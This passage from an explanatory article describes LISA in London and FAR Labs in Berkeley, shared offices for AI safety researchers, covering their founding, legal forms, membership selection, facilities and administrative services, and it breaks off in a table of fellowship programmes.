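# LISA and FAR Labs: shared offices for new AI safety organizations

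## What LISA and FAR Labs are

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) and FAR Labs are shared offices for people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. LISA is in London and FAR Labs is in Berkeley, California; both opened in 2023. Safe AI London Ltd, a charity, runs LISA, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, runs FAR Labs. Each operator decides who may work in its office. Most of the people who work there don't work for the operator. Some belong to member organizations, which are small bodies that use the office under their own name and management. Others are independent researchers, or remote staff of a university or company elsewhere. Some come as a cohort, a group of fellows or trainees who share the office during a programme that lasts weeks or months.

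LISA and FAR Labs accept only people whose work is AI safety or close to it, whereas a commercial coworking company will rent a desk to nearly anyone. FAR.AI also counts AI governance, advocacy and fundraising for the field as qualifying work.

### The gap after training

Fellowships bring many new researchers into AI safety. The most important one for these two offices is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs trainees with experienced mentors for a few months. Afterward, a fellow may have a promising half-finished project and perhaps a grant to continue, but no employer, no desk and nobody to arrange a visa. Two founders with a first grant also have to set up a legal entity themselves so that they can receive the money, hire people and file accounts.

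In their announcement of LISA, founders Fox, Brozowski and colleagues divided the path from interested newcomer to productive researcher into phases. They meant LISA to help people move from training into established work, a late step they called the critical bottleneck. They argued that strong people who finish MATS or a relevant PhD struggle to find a job in the field because organizations and universities have so few openings. Those who carry on alone get less done, partly because no one nearby challenges their ideas.

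According to the same account, new organizations face other obstacles. Founders without a large network struggle to find a co-founder or make their first hires. Legal and administrative work takes time away from research. Ordinary offices suit the work badly because some research conversations are too sensitive to hold among strangers, and those strangers can't help install a machine-learning library or spend ten minutes criticizing a new idea. An organization of three or four people also has trouble attracting speakers and an audience for them.

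This is plausible, and it comes from people who had watched MATS fellows finish and look for work. But they were also asking for donations at the time, and they gave no figure for how many good researchers the gap stops. An office immediately solves the lack of premises and probably helps with isolation. It does nothing directly about the shortage of jobs, and it helps with paperwork only if the operator employs someone to do it.

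LISA's founders planned two services to handle the paperwork, which they listed as "upcoming". The first was fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing nonprofit receives and administers grants for a project that has no legal entity of its own. For example, the Safe AI Forum started as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI and became an independent nonprofit in 2025, according to *Lilian Hughes*, FAR.AI's profile of a colleague on the project. The second was to act as employer of record, legally employing and paying staff who work for another project. To address the lack of salaries, the founders proposed annual research fellowships for people who had already done good work in MATS or a doctorate.

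### FAR Labs in Berkeley

FAR Labs opened first, in downtown Berkeley in March 2023. It is a programme of FAR.AI, which began in July 2022. FAR.AI also does its own research, some of it on how strong AI systems can fail against an adversary (its best-known target was a superhuman Go program). It also runs workshops that introduce machine-learning researchers to AI safety.

By October 2023 the office had about 30 members, and FAR AI, as the nonprofit then called itself, put out an open call for more. Most of the 30 came from four anchor organizations, which are large member organizations that supply many of the people in an office. FAR AI planned to add one to three organizations and perhaps a few individuals, for a total of 40 to 50 people. Organizations had priority over independent researchers.

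FAR Labs grew quickly, and FAR.AI reported in its end-of-year round-up, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), that the office had about 40 members by 1 December, already the bottom of its target range. The users it named were MATS, AI Impacts (a group that studies how AI development may unfold), several independent researchers and FAR.AI itself. The count of 40 therefore overstates how many outsiders the office was helping. FAR.AI had about 12 full-time staff at the time, and if most of them worked from the office, they made up about a quarter of the members. Three operations staff ran the office, and they also supported FAR.AI's researchers and produced its events.

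FAR.AI's *Programs* page still lists FAR Labs and describes it as a working office with desks, call booths and an event space for 50 people. Individuals and organizations can apply. The page has no current head count.

### LISA in London

LISA grew out of MATS's London operations. In October 2022, before LISA existed, Open Philanthropy recommended a $457,380 grant to Conjecture, a London AI company, for its collaboration with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which was then running MATS (*Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*). LISA and MATS also share people, including Ryan Kidd, whom LISA billed at a May 2026 talk as co-executive director of MATS and co-founder of LISA.

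The founders incorporated the company behind LISA on 19 June 2023 and opened the office that September. LISA's early member organizations were Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior; Leap Labs, which works on interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a trained model); and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Two programmes also used the office: the MATS extension, in which selected fellows continue their projects, and ARENA, a course in the engineering skills that safety research needs.

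LISA's first office was in east London. Endole's *Safe Ai London Ltd*, a company-data page, shows that the company's registered address was in a Techspace building on Commercial Road until 27 March 2024. In a reply to a comment on the founding announcement, LISA's team said they expected to move to Old Street or Shoreditch within months, partly to accommodate more people. The move probably happened in 2024. The March date is only a hint, since a company can change its registered address without moving offices, but LISA was giving Old Street as its location by early 2025.

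Its legal status changed over the same period. Safe AI London Ltd is a company limited by guarantee, a common British form for nonprofits, with no shareholders to pay dividends to. It adopted new articles on 25 July 2024, and three of the founders, James Fox, Mike Brozowski and Christian Smith, resigned as directors the same day. Charities in England normally keep paid staff off their boards, which would explain the timing. The company registered as a charity on 14 January 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* entry. Its charitable objects are education and research in AI safety, and the safe development and regulation of AI. For now, it pursues them almost entirely by running the office.

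Weeks after registering, LISA advertised for its first chief executive, with a deadline of 24 February 2025. LISA told a reader who asked that Brozowski, the operations director, and Fox, the research director, had led it jointly until then. The new chief executive would manage five full-time staff, raise money, coordinate admissions and answer to the trustees. The Charity Commission's register lists trustees but not employees, so it does not show who was hired.

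LISA was still busy in the first half of 2026. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* page listed six trustees in May, one of whom had joined on 19 March. That spring, LISA's public calendar included hackathons with BlueDot Impact, a talk on automating research into controlling AI systems, and a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill, for which more than 120 people had signed up.

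| | FAR Labs | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | March 2023 | September 2023 |
| Location | Downtown Berkeley, California | Old Street area, London; at first Commercial Road |
| Legal form | Programme of the nonprofit FAR.AI | Charity and company limited by guarantee, Safe AI London Ltd |
| Size | About 30 members in October 2023, about 40 in December 2023 | Several organizations and programmes, plus individuals affiliated with more than 50 other bodies, in February 2025 |
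| Kinds of user | FAR.AI's own staff, other organizations, MATS, independent researchers, visitors | Organizations, cohorts from several programmes, individual residents, visitors, affiliates who mainly attend events |

The sizes of LISA and FAR Labs can't be compared directly, because LISA's figure of 50 counts the universities and organizations its individual researchers belong to. It doesn't show how many desks are in use on a given day.

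The difference in legal form matters because FAR.AI could close FAR Labs and still be a research organization, whereas LISA would need a new purpose if it closed its office. The two offices also differ in their mix of users. FAR.AI wanted to prioritize organizations. LISA's advertisement of February 2025 listed two resident organizations, Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact, and six programmes, so many of its users come and go seasonally. The two operators are linked through Adam Gleave, who is FAR.AI's chief executive and a LISA trustee.

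### Why London

Berkeley was an obvious location because several of the leading AI companies and a large share of the safety field were already in the San Francisco Bay Area. Fox and colleagues gave several reasons for choosing London, which was less obvious.

The first was that London, they wrote, was the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI labs had offices, and they named Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The second was that London has many researchers and software engineers who would like to work on AI safety but can't or won't move to California because of a visa, a partner, family or a preference for living somewhere else. Britain's immigration rules were also easier than America's for a fellowship that wanted to bring in trainees from abroad. The British government had hosted the first international AI safety summit and set up an AI Safety Institute to test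 advanced models, and researchers and policymakers in London are within half an hour of each other. The Old Street area also had good links to the stations that serve Oxford, Cambridge and continental Europe.

Lewis Hammond, research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, made much the same argument in LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*, and also cited the nearby universities. Because LISA published the testimonial itself, it is weak evidence of the office's value, but its description of London is easy to check and accurate.

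Events since the announcement have mostly strengthened this case. OpenAI and Anthropic have both expanded in London, according to Mediafax's *Silicon Valley are un nou rival* (2026), which cites an article in *Nature*. The government's institute, now the AI Security Institute, has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in public funding, according to a 2026 New York Times report also published by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing.

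But more employers in London also means more jobs there, and the shortage of jobs was half of the argument for LISA. Fox and colleagues did address a related worry, that the government institute would make LISA redundant. They said the institute evaluates the risks of the most advanced models, while LISA would be a place for fundamental research. That distinction is less clear than it sounds, because Apollo Research, their leading example of a member organization, evaluates models and was a partner of the institute. Their reply also doesn't address the institute as a rival employer. They gave a better answer to that elsewhere in the announcement, where they counted a resident's move to a safety job in industry as a success for LISA. On this view, the office is a place for people to be productive until they find a good job, so a growing job market shortens their stay but doesn't make the office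 pointless.

The last argument for LISA was that London then had no other office only for AI safety professionals, according to Fox and colleagues, whereas Berkeley had Constellation as well as FAR Labs, and Oxford had Trajan House. If they were right, people LISA turned away in 2023 had no close substitute in the city, while those FAR Labs turned away might have had one a few streets away.

### Offices or incubators?

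An incubator helps new organizations form and survive, usually with some mix of space, money, training and introductions. Both operators have used the word loosely to describe themselves.

In the fullest version of the founding announcement, LISA's mission was to build a home for AI safety research in London "by incubating individual AI safety researchers and small organisations". In an edited version, Fox and colleagues wrote that LISA would "accommodate professional AI safety projects", and LISA's later strategy overview uses the same verb. Accommodating a project is a smaller commitment than incubating one, and closer to what an office can reliably do. However, the edited announcement still lists LISA among the field's incubators, next to Constellation and FAR Labs.

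FAR.AI's use of the term "incubator" is less clear. At the end of 2023 it described the whole nonprofit as an incubator and accelerator, mostly meaning that its own staff tried out research directions and put more people on the promising ones. FAR Labs in particular aimed to "incubate and accelerate early-stage organizations and research agendas" through knowledge sharing and mutual support between members. FAR.AI did not mention funding in that description, and the help came more from other members than from FAR.AI itself. It now describes the office more modestly, as support for an ecosystem of organizations.

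LISA's office has hosted Catalyze Impact, an incubator that helps would-be founders of AI safety organizations find co-founders and first funding. LISA's 2025 advertisement listed it as one of six programmes.

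## How members are chosen

FAR Labs chooses members mostly by what they work on. For long-term desks, LISA's founders also wanted evidence that the applicant's research was good, and they asked the heads of organizations already in the building to help judge it.

### Getting into FAR Labs

FAR.AI uses the same application form for members and visitors at FAR Labs. Researchers passing through Berkeley can work there free for up to four weeks, according to *Programs*. Longer stays generally require a paid membership. *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024) also describes a part-time option, "Community Collaborators", for "select" researchers and technologists who already live in the Bay Area, who still have to apply.

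FAR.AI counted over 1,000 visitor-days in 2024, or about four visitors on an average working day. Some of them were on FAR.AI's own residency and retreat programmes rather than visiting on their own initiative. A four-week visit is long enough for the staff to learn whether someone would make a good member, though FAR.AI doesn't describe the visits as a trial.

In October 2023, FAR.AI required members to be actively working on AI safety or a related area, including advocacy, fundraising and field-building (bringing more people and institutions into the field). The rule concerns the subject of the work and sets no minimum standard of research, which suits early-stage organizations because they have little to show yet. FAR.AI had been looser that spring, when its job advertisement *Director of FAR Labs* (2023) mentioned members who were trying to improve humanity's long-term future in ways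 other than AI safety.

FAR.AI didn't explain why it gave organizations priority over individuals. One likely reason is that admitting a five-person organization fills five desks with a single decision, and the organization will probably stay longer than a researcher on a one-year grant. The policy puts independent researchers at a disadvantage, and they have no colleagues to go back to if FAR.AI turns them down.

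In 2023 FAR.AI wrote of AI safety and related issues, but it now invites people "committed to advancing trustworthy & secure AI". Read literally, the new phrase is narrower, since it fits an engineer who tests models for weaknesses better than it fits a fundraiser. But FAR.AI probably didn't mean to exclude anybody. It still uses the term "AI safety" on the same page, and in a 2025 job advertisement, *Co-working Space Manager*, it counted "safety advocates" among the more than 40 people who worked at the office.

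Job advertisements suggest that FAR.AI's staff choose the members of FAR Labs. In 2023 the new director of FAR Labs was to run the application process, refine the criteria and talk to prospective members. The director would report to the chief operations officer and work closely with the chief executive. It isn't clear who makes the decisions now. The space manager FAR.AI sought in 2025 would give tours and help new members settle in, but the listed duties did not include choosing them.

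Neither advertisement mentions existing members voting on applicants. FAR.AI has a stake in who is admitted, because its own staff work in the office and some applicants may compete with it for grants or engineers. It asked for a director with experience working around researchers, but did not ask for a research background. A director without one can easily check whether someone works on AI safety, but would need advice to tell a good interpretability paper from a bad one.

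### LISA's classes of membership

LISA originally divided its members into four classes.

| Class | Meant for | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate | People who mainly want the events | Talks, workshops and other events |
| Visiting | People whose main workplace is elsewhere | Communal areas, the online chat group and desks they can book |
| Resident | Individuals who need a long-term desk | A desk at any hour, meals and meeting rooms |
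| Organization | Groups that apply as one body | Resident privileges for their people, private offices if any are free, and the right to run events and programmes |

LISA's team expected many applications from researchers in the United States or Europe who wanted a short-term base in London. They also expected experts in Britain who would come in once or twice a week. Fox and colleagues wrote that LISA hosted a limited number of short-term visitors free, but they did not give a maximum stay, which is four weeks at FAR Labs.

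LISA's *Membership overview*, which appears to be the later version of the page, lists only visiting and organization members. LISA may have dropped affiliates because it now announces talks on a public calendar, with a separate tier for approved members.

The missing resident class is harder to explain. If LISA has really stopped offering long-term desks to individuals, a researcher with no organization can now come only as a visitor, a class LISA intends for people who mostly work elsewhere. This would be a large change for an office whose founders wanted to help people who finish MATS without a job. It would also make LISA more like FAR Labs, which prefers organizations. LISA still had many individual researchers in February 2025, but it didn't say which class they belonged to.

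LISA admits an organization once, and the organization then decides whom to hire. Programmes such as ARENA also pick their own trainees. Many of the people at LISA on a given day may therefore never have been selected by LISA itself. As a safeguard, LISA can withdraw membership at its "complete discretion" from an organization, one of its employees or a programme participant. The published rule does not list grounds for withdrawal or provide for an appeal.

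### What LISA looks for

Fox and colleagues named three criteria for residents and organizations: alignment with LISA's mission, existing research competence and cultural fit. The first is close to FAR Labs' rule about subject matter, but requiring research competence goes well beyond that rule. LISA would mostly limit residencies to people who had already done good AI safety research or had a convincing reference instead. It also wanted signs of humility and curiosity.

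To check this, LISA's team asked for references from MATS mentors, PhD supervisors or industry employers. They also drew on their own experience of choosing mentors and fellows for MATS. Under these rules, a fellow who has just finished MATS with a paper and a mentor who will vouch for her is a much easier case than someone who has read widely and has a good idea but has never worked with a researcher.

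The founders justified this preference by arguing that lone researchers get less done. They thought support should mostly go to people who already have a mentor or collaborators, with exceptions for those with an outstanding record who would work well with new collaborators. This is in some tension with their case for LISA, which was partly based on those same lone researchers. Their position makes more sense if LISA is for people near the end of their training and leaves beginners to the courses and fellowships it hosts.

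LISA announced no fixed term for residents. It planned to review their impact regularly and ask whether LISA was still the best place to support their work. Recipients of the research fellowships it hoped to fund would meet with the research director biweekly and submit a progress report every three months.

The criteria also do not specify how many places should go to people outside technical research. In a comment on the founding announcement, a reader interested in policy welcomed a "70/30 split" between technical and non-technical work, using "non-technical" to mean mainly legal, social and political research. The reader hoped LISA would treat the split as a flexible goal and suggested raising the 30 percent, arguing that policy researchers are the ones who can explain technical findings to governments.

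LISA's team agreed that such researchers were vital, but replied that there was "certainly no rigid split" and that they would judge each application on the membership criteria. The figure was therefore not a quota. The team neither confirmed it nor explained where it came from, so it is weak evidence of who worked at LISA.

### Who decides at LISA

LISA said on Manifund, a website where projects ask for donations, that admissions were decided by its research director, its operations director and an advisory board of leaders of member organizations. The board had five people, including Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research.

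LISA worried about losing its best members, so it also used frequent board meetings to make sure that these leaders felt heard and that their organizations got what they needed. This meant LISA was asking the people it was trying hardest to keep happy to judge newcomers. An operations director would find it awkward to overrule the head of a large member organization about who gets the next free office.

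This arrangement may no longer hold. By 2025 the new chief executive's tasks included coordinating admissions, and LISA's advertisement for the job did not mention an advisory board. Coordinating admissions doesn't necessarily mean deciding them, so member organizations could still have a say. But LISA doesn't appear to have confirmed this publicly since, so the board's role is certain only as part of the founding design.

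The trustees are legally responsible for controlling the charity's work and management. There is no evidence that they vote on individual applications, but the chief executive could easily bring a large decision to them. Two of the six trustees on the Charity Commission's 2026 list, Ryan Kidd of MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, have interests elsewhere in the field.

Kidd's conflict of interest is more direct, because LISA's office has housed the MATS extension. If LISA had to choose between MATS and another programme for the same rooms, or decide what to charge MATS, he would have a stake on both sides. MATS had more influence at LISA at the start, when two of LISA's four directors, Kidd and Christian Smith, also co-directed MATS.

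Gleave's conflict is milder. FAR Labs and LISA are too far apart to compete for many of the same members, although FAR.AI and LISA have both received money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Gleave and Kidd also know far more about this kind of office than most people a charity could recruit. English charity law generally lets people with outside interests serve as trustees if they declare a conflict and don't let it affect a decision, which in practice usually means leaving the room. Gleave and Kidd are two of six trustees, so they can't outvote the other four.

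### Letting members judge applicants

The best reason to consult members is that they can judge the work. AI safety is a young field without settled methods, and a proposal that looks odd to an administrator may look promising or doomed to someone who has tried something similar. The choice also affects members directly, since they may discuss unpublished or sensitive findings at lunch and will probably do so less freely beside someone they had no chance to object to.

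Members can also restrain the operator, which has a financial reason to fill desks. When LISA described its advisory board, it was budgeting for an office with room for 120 researchers, so it had many desks to fill, but the board's members had good reason to care whether the newcomers were good.

When the head of a member organization assesses an applicant, the applicant may be a competitor. Two small groups that both work on interpretability will want some of the same grants and hires, so the group already inside has a reason to find fault with the other. Favoritism is just as possible, since in a small field many applicants will be friends or former colleagues of someone on the board. There is no public example of either problem at LISA, but an applicant who lost a place this way would have trouble finding out.

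Shared taste is a problem even if everyone is honest. LISA's founders had run MATS. They used their experience of choosing its fellows, asked its mentors for references and housed the MATS extension. People who learned in the same place what good research looks like tend to agree about applicants, and it's easy to mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Judging "cultural fit" makes this worse, because the phrase is so vague that it can mean little more than getting along with current members.

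Fox and colleagues saw this danger and promised to guard against groupthink, mainly by supporting many different research agendas, because nobody knows which will turn out to be useful. If the agendas differ enough, they won't all fail for the same reason. The founders expected some of the ideas at LISA to fail, and took this as a sign that they were diversifying enough.

Early residents worked on such different problems that a single narrow-minded judge probably wouldn't have backed them all. According to LISA, residents in the MATS extension had helped develop at least six research agendas. One used sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable features inside a model. Another tried to define situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. A third worked on the causal foundations of AI safety.

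However, all six came through the same programme and are technical. Admitting a variety of agendas also doesn't help an applicant whose agenda none of the judges likes. The founders would have answered the objection more directly by proposing a few places outside the board's control, but they didn't.

People without contacts have the hardest time getting in. When the founders announced LISA, they had advertised it only by word of mouth, so most early members must have heard of it from somebody they knew. LISA accepts a convincing reference in place of a research record, which helps outsiders a little, but a self-taught engineer who has never had a mentor has neither. Her realistic route is to get into a programme such as ARENA first and then apply to LISA. FAR Labs' rule is easier for her to meet, since she only has to be working on the right subject, but she competes there with organizations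 that have priority.

Neither operator seems to have published how many people apply, how many it accepts or why it turns people down. Fox and colleagues called LISA's selection "rigorous", but outsiders can't check that without those numbers. The missing information also makes it hard to tell how much of the members' later success comes from the office and how much from picking people who would have done well anyway. LISA could make it much clearer whether contacts help applicants get in by publishing how many applicants had no link to MATS or to a member organization, and how many of those it accepted.

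## Desks, meals and shared administration

Three researchers with their first grant need a room, desks, monitors and a fast internet connection. Somebody has to arrange food, let visitors in and deal with the cleaners. The researchers also need a legal entity that can receive the grant, employment contracts, payroll and a visa for anyone from abroad.

FAR Labs and LISA supply the premises and the staff who run them. Member organizations handle most of their own legal and employment work, although LISA's founders hoped to take on some of it.

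| Kind of help | Task | FAR Labs | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Desks, monitors, internet | Yes | Yes |
| Facilities | Meeting rooms and call booths | Yes | Yes |
| Facilities | Food | Lunch, dinner and snacks | Lunch, dinner and snacks for residents |
| Office operations | Supplies, repairs, cleaning | Space manager | Operations staff |
| Office operations | Visitors and everyday problems | Space manager | Front-of-house team |
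| Legal and employment services | Visas | None listed | "Immigration support", without published details |
| Legal and employment services | Contracts and payroll | None listed | Planned, with no sign of a launch |
| Legal and employment services | A legal entity to receive grants | None listed, though FAR.AI itself sponsored one project | Planned, with no sign of a launch |

### Facilities

FAR Labs has adjustable-height desks with 4K monitors and wired gigabit internet, and caterers bring lunch and dinner every day, according to *Programs*. The 2023 call for members, *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, also mentioned private offices, hot desks and a gym.

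LISA's facilities are similar. It offers programmes that want to use the office a full workstation with a 32-inch monitor for each participant, a gigabit connection and access at any hour. Participants get credits for meeting rooms and phone booths, presumably so that no one group can take them all.

The meals LISA provides may differ between residents and programmes. The founders promised residents lunch and dinner, but the offer to programmes mentions only a pantry with breakfast items, fruit and drinks. Programmes may pay for meals separately. LISA still provided meals in February 2025, when it offered its next chief executive daily lunches and dinners.

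Being able to bring in guests matters more to some members than to others, and someone who meets officials every week may value it more than a monitor. The reader who commented on the policy side of the founding announcement described travelling to London and visiting four or five places in a day for meetings, because suitable venues were hard to book. The reader asked whether researchers could have visitors at LISA, and Fox and colleagues replied that residents could.

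### Running the office

FAR.AI's advertisement for a co-working space manager shows the kind of work that members avoid. The manager orders catering and supplies, controls access to the building, and finds and supervises the companies that clean and repair it. When an organization grows or leaves, the manager rearranges the desks. The manager also looks after the systems for booking rooms, checking in visitors and giving people IT access, writes the office handbook, and sets up the room, food and sound for events of up to 75 people.

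FAR.AI wanted a co-working space manager who would be in the building five days a week and work with a separate community manager and the operations team. It filled the post, and *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* lists one such manager among the operations staff.

LISA advertised a more junior job, *Front of House Coordinator*, with a salary of £28,000 to £32,000. The coordinator would join an existing front-of-house team and be the first person members go to with any problem. LISA asked for experience in a hotel reception, a members' club or a coworking space, and warned that guests would range from students to government officials. The shift ran from 10 a.m. to 7 p.m., so residents working at midnight probably have no one to ask for a replacement if a monitor fails.

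More senior staff handled the rest. LISA's funding appeal on Manifund listed an operations lead who ran the research centre day to day and an office manager with a background in hospitality. Both seem to have reported to Brozowski, who had run operations at financial technology companies before managing MATS's business operations in London.

Neither advertisement lists members' contracts, accounts or payroll among the duties, so a member organization still needs someone to manage its own staff. For example, Apollo Research, one of LISA's oldest and largest members, has a People & Operations Manager, Joping Chai, who appeared on a panel about such jobs called *AI Safety Needs Generalists*.

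### How much a shared manager saves

FAR.AI offered its space manager $90,000 to $125,000 a year, for an office of just over 40 people. That is about $2,250 to $3,125 per person. An organization of five that hired its own manager at the same salary would pay $18,000 to $25,000 per person, about eight times as much.

This overstates the benefit of sharing, because it wouldn't make sense for an organization of five to hire a full-time office manager. One of the founders would order the desks, and somebody would go out for sandwiches. Sharing mostly saves the founders time. If running the office would otherwise take a founder five hours a week (a made-up but plausible figure), sharing frees about 250 hours a year. That's about six working weeks, which in the first year the founder could spend on research, hiring or looking for the next grant.

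Even this may overstate the time saved, because founders could instead rent desks from a commercial coworking company, which also employs cleaners and a receptionist. LISA probably began as a customer of one, since its first registered address was the building of Techspace, which rents offices to technology companies. Compared with a commercial office, FAR Labs and LISA save founders less time, and the saving is mainly on meals, equipment and occasional requests that a receptionist wouldn't know how to handle.

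Hosting another organization adds less work for the operator than the average suggests. FAR.AI had more than 30 staff of its own when it advertised the job, and even if only some of them worked in Berkeley, it needed someone to order their lunch and let in repair workers. Adding a five-person organization to the catering order takes minutes. But some work grows with membership, such as giving tours, helping new starters and handling complaints about the meeting rooms.

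In testimonials published by LISA, people from three of its early member organizations said the office had reduced their administrative work. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote that LISA's help with tasks like organizing food and getting office equipment freed up time, though he put the benefit of having talented people nearby first. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs said that a managed workspace reduced the company's operational burden, and she praised the management. Will Saunter of BlueDot Impact said the office had "significantly lightened our logistical workload".

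Hobbhahn's examples are tasks one would expect a good office manager to take over. None of the three mentioned help with payroll, visas or legal work, and none estimated how many hours they had saved. Hobbhahn and Rumbelow were also on LISA's advisory board, so they were praising an organization they advised.

An organization's decision to stay in an office is better evidence of the office's value than its praise. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, LASR Labs, a research programme based at LISA, still named Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact among the office's users. It did not name Leap Labs, but its list gave only examples. Apollo and BlueDot could have moved out, so their staying suggests that the whole package is worth having, although it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the catering and how much from the other people in the office.

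### Payroll, visas and grants

Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* explains that a fiscal sponsor receives a project's grant, issues contracts, pays salaries and expenses, files the tax returns and checks that the project spends the money on a charitable purpose. This can spare three researchers with a grant and no organization months of paperwork.

LISA doesn't appear to have launched the fiscal sponsorship, employer-of-record service or research fellowships that its founders had planned. By February 2025, more than a year after it opened, LISA was calling the office its "primary project". It told candidates for chief executive that there was "scope to develop new programmes" but didn't mention the two services or the fellowships, although a new chief executive would have wanted to know if LISA was handling other projects' payrolls.

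LISA's entry in the Charity Commission's register is consistent with this. It says that LISA provides buildings, services and advice, and sponsors or undertakes research. It doesn't include the register's standard categories for making grants to individuals or providing human resources. Charities choose these categories when they register and don't always update them, so the entry is only supporting evidence.

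A lack of money would explain the missing fellowships. LISA wanted to fund ten fellows at about $100,000 each, but included them only in the most expensive of the three budgets it showed donors. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* records a grant of £640,000 (about $821,000) over two years to support the coworking space. One year of fellowships would have cost about $1 million, more than the whole grant.

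Open Philanthropy recommended a larger grant in March 2025, this time for general support, which LISA could have spent on fellowships. But the grant record, Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025), describes LISA's work as supporting the London community and providing "infrastructural support" to AI safety initiatives. That phrase could equally refer to fiscal sponsorship or desks.

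Before LISA became a charity in January 2025, it was also poorly suited to being a fiscal sponsor, because it couldn't receive donations for projects that needed a charity to do so. Both services also carry risk, since a fiscal sponsor is responsible for how a project spends its grant, and an employer of record can face a claim from a person it has never managed. The five people already running a busy office had good reasons not to offer either service.

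Immigration help is harder to judge. Fox and colleagues listed it, along with help finding accommodation, among the things LISA already provided, but didn't say whether it meant advice, a letter of support or something more. This matters because a skilled-worker visa in Britain normally requires an employer with a licence to sponsor it. An office can help an independent researcher fill in the forms, but it can't sponsor her unless it employs her. LISA said it might sponsor a visa for its own chief executive.

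FAR.AI's sponsorship of the Safe AI Forum, which began in 2023, was separate from FAR Labs. The Forum organizes meetings between Chinese and Western scientists about extreme risks from AI. FAR.AI had helped organize the first with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who later founded the Forum. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), both sides always meant the sponsorship to be temporary. Once the Forum had its own US tax-exempt status, the two teams moved its activities to the new organization.

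*Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, another FAR.AI page, dates the split to the second half of 2024. However, FAR.AI still described itself as the Forum's fiscal sponsor in its newsletter at the end of that year, and it did not announce that the transfer was complete until May 2025. The Forum probably became a separate legal entity in 2024 and took over its own affairs over the following months.

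The Forum shows how fiscal sponsorship can help a young project, which in this case had time to build up its staff before becoming an independent organization. But the Forum grew out of FAR.AI's own work, and there is no indication that FAR Labs members can ask for the same sponsorship. *Programs* lists no legal or payroll services among the office's services.

Members can get these services elsewhere. Convergence Analysis, an American nonprofit that does its own AI safety research, acts as fiscal sponsor for a handful of outside teams. A sponsor doesn't need to be in the same city as the teams it sponsors. This weakens the case for an office operator to offer these services, at least in the United States. A British team with an American sponsor would still have to work out how to employ people in Britain.

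### Management training

FAR.AI had a different plan for helping organizations run themselves. It spent the first six months at FAR Labs on the premises, food and equipment. From 2024, FAR Labs staff planned to offer programmes in research and operational skills to members and others in the field. They were "particularly excited" about training members to build and expand effective teams. In December 2023 FAR.AI was still promising "tailored programs and training for members".

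This would have suited the members well. Many founders of AI safety organizations are researchers who have never hired anyone, and a desk doesn't help them tell whether a new employee is struggling.

FAR.AI doesn't seem to have delivered the planned training, at least not as a programme it thought worth reporting. *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* lists a weekly seminar, residencies, retreats and visitors at FAR Labs, but no management course. The current description of the office lists seminars, workshops and social gatherings. One of those workshops may have been about hiring, and members surely ask each other for advice, but that falls well short of the plan.

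There are three possible reasons. FAR.AI intended to pay for programmes with grants, while members' dues covered the office, so the training needed a funder who wanted it. FAR.AI was also still building its own administration, and in October 2024 it was advertising for its first specialist in managing staff, according to *People Operations Specialist / Manager* (2024). *Ben Goldhaber*, the director of FAR Labs from mid-2023, was a natural person to lead such training because he had worked in operations at technology companies and startups, but he left in early 2025.

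### What members give up

A member organization saves time by letting the operator make decisions, including some that matter. At FAR Labs, staff decide where the desks go and write the rules for using the office after hours. At LISA, an organization gets a private office only if one is free. A founder who rents her own rooms needs only the landlord's agreement to put up a wall or change the locks.

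Security is the most awkward part of sharing an office. Even in one reserved for AI safety, the person at the next desk may work for a rival or have friends at the company whose model is being discussed. An organization that tests unreleased models under a confidentiality agreement may need a locked room, its own network and a say in who can see its screens. At FAR Labs, the space manager handles building and IT access for everyone, so one access mistake could affect several organizations.

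A shared office can also run short of space when its members grow. An organization that grew from five people to fifteen would fill about a third of the 40 to 50 places FAR.AI planned in 2023, and FAR.AI would have to ask it to leave or turn others away. LISA's founders gave their members' growing needs as one reason for moving to a larger office.

That move solved one problem but created another for the members, who had to go along or find another office by a date they hadn't chosen. Hobbhahn had said in advance that Apollo intended to stay with LISA even if the location changed. A smaller organization might have been less willing to move if its staff had all rented flats near Commercial Road.

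An organization that eventually leaves a shared office has to do the work it put off, such as signing a lease and finding a caterer, and do it for more people. By then it will at least be able to afford help. An office manager is a reasonable hire for an organization of 25 but makes little sense for three founders living on their first grant.

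## Fellowship cohorts in the building

A training course that needs 30 desks for five weeks can take a block of desks at LISA instead of signing a lease. The organizers choose the fellows, hire the teachers and write the timetable, and many also cover housing or living expenses. LISA provides the office, where the fellows work alongside the researchers already based there. When the course ends, the cohort leaves and another can move in.

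Programmes also raise their own money. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program 2025* records a grant of £817,200 (about $1 million) for ARENA, and Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records £230,010 (about $289,000) for LASR Labs. LISA therefore doesn't have to pay for teachers or stipends, which helps explain how its small staff can host so many trainees.

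LISA will host a programme if it supports LISA's purpose of advancing AI safety and reducing the risk of global catastrophe from advanced AI. Its published offer to organizers sets no minimum length or cohort size and gives no prices. Besides a desk, fellows get lunchtime talks, a weekly breakfast club, paper discussions and seminars with well-known researchers. An organizer new to London would take a long time to arrange all that for a single course.

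### Who comes, and for how long

At least three of the six programmes LISA listed in February 2025 have used the office in 2026 or plan to return.

| Programme | What fellows do | Latest public sign of it at LISA |
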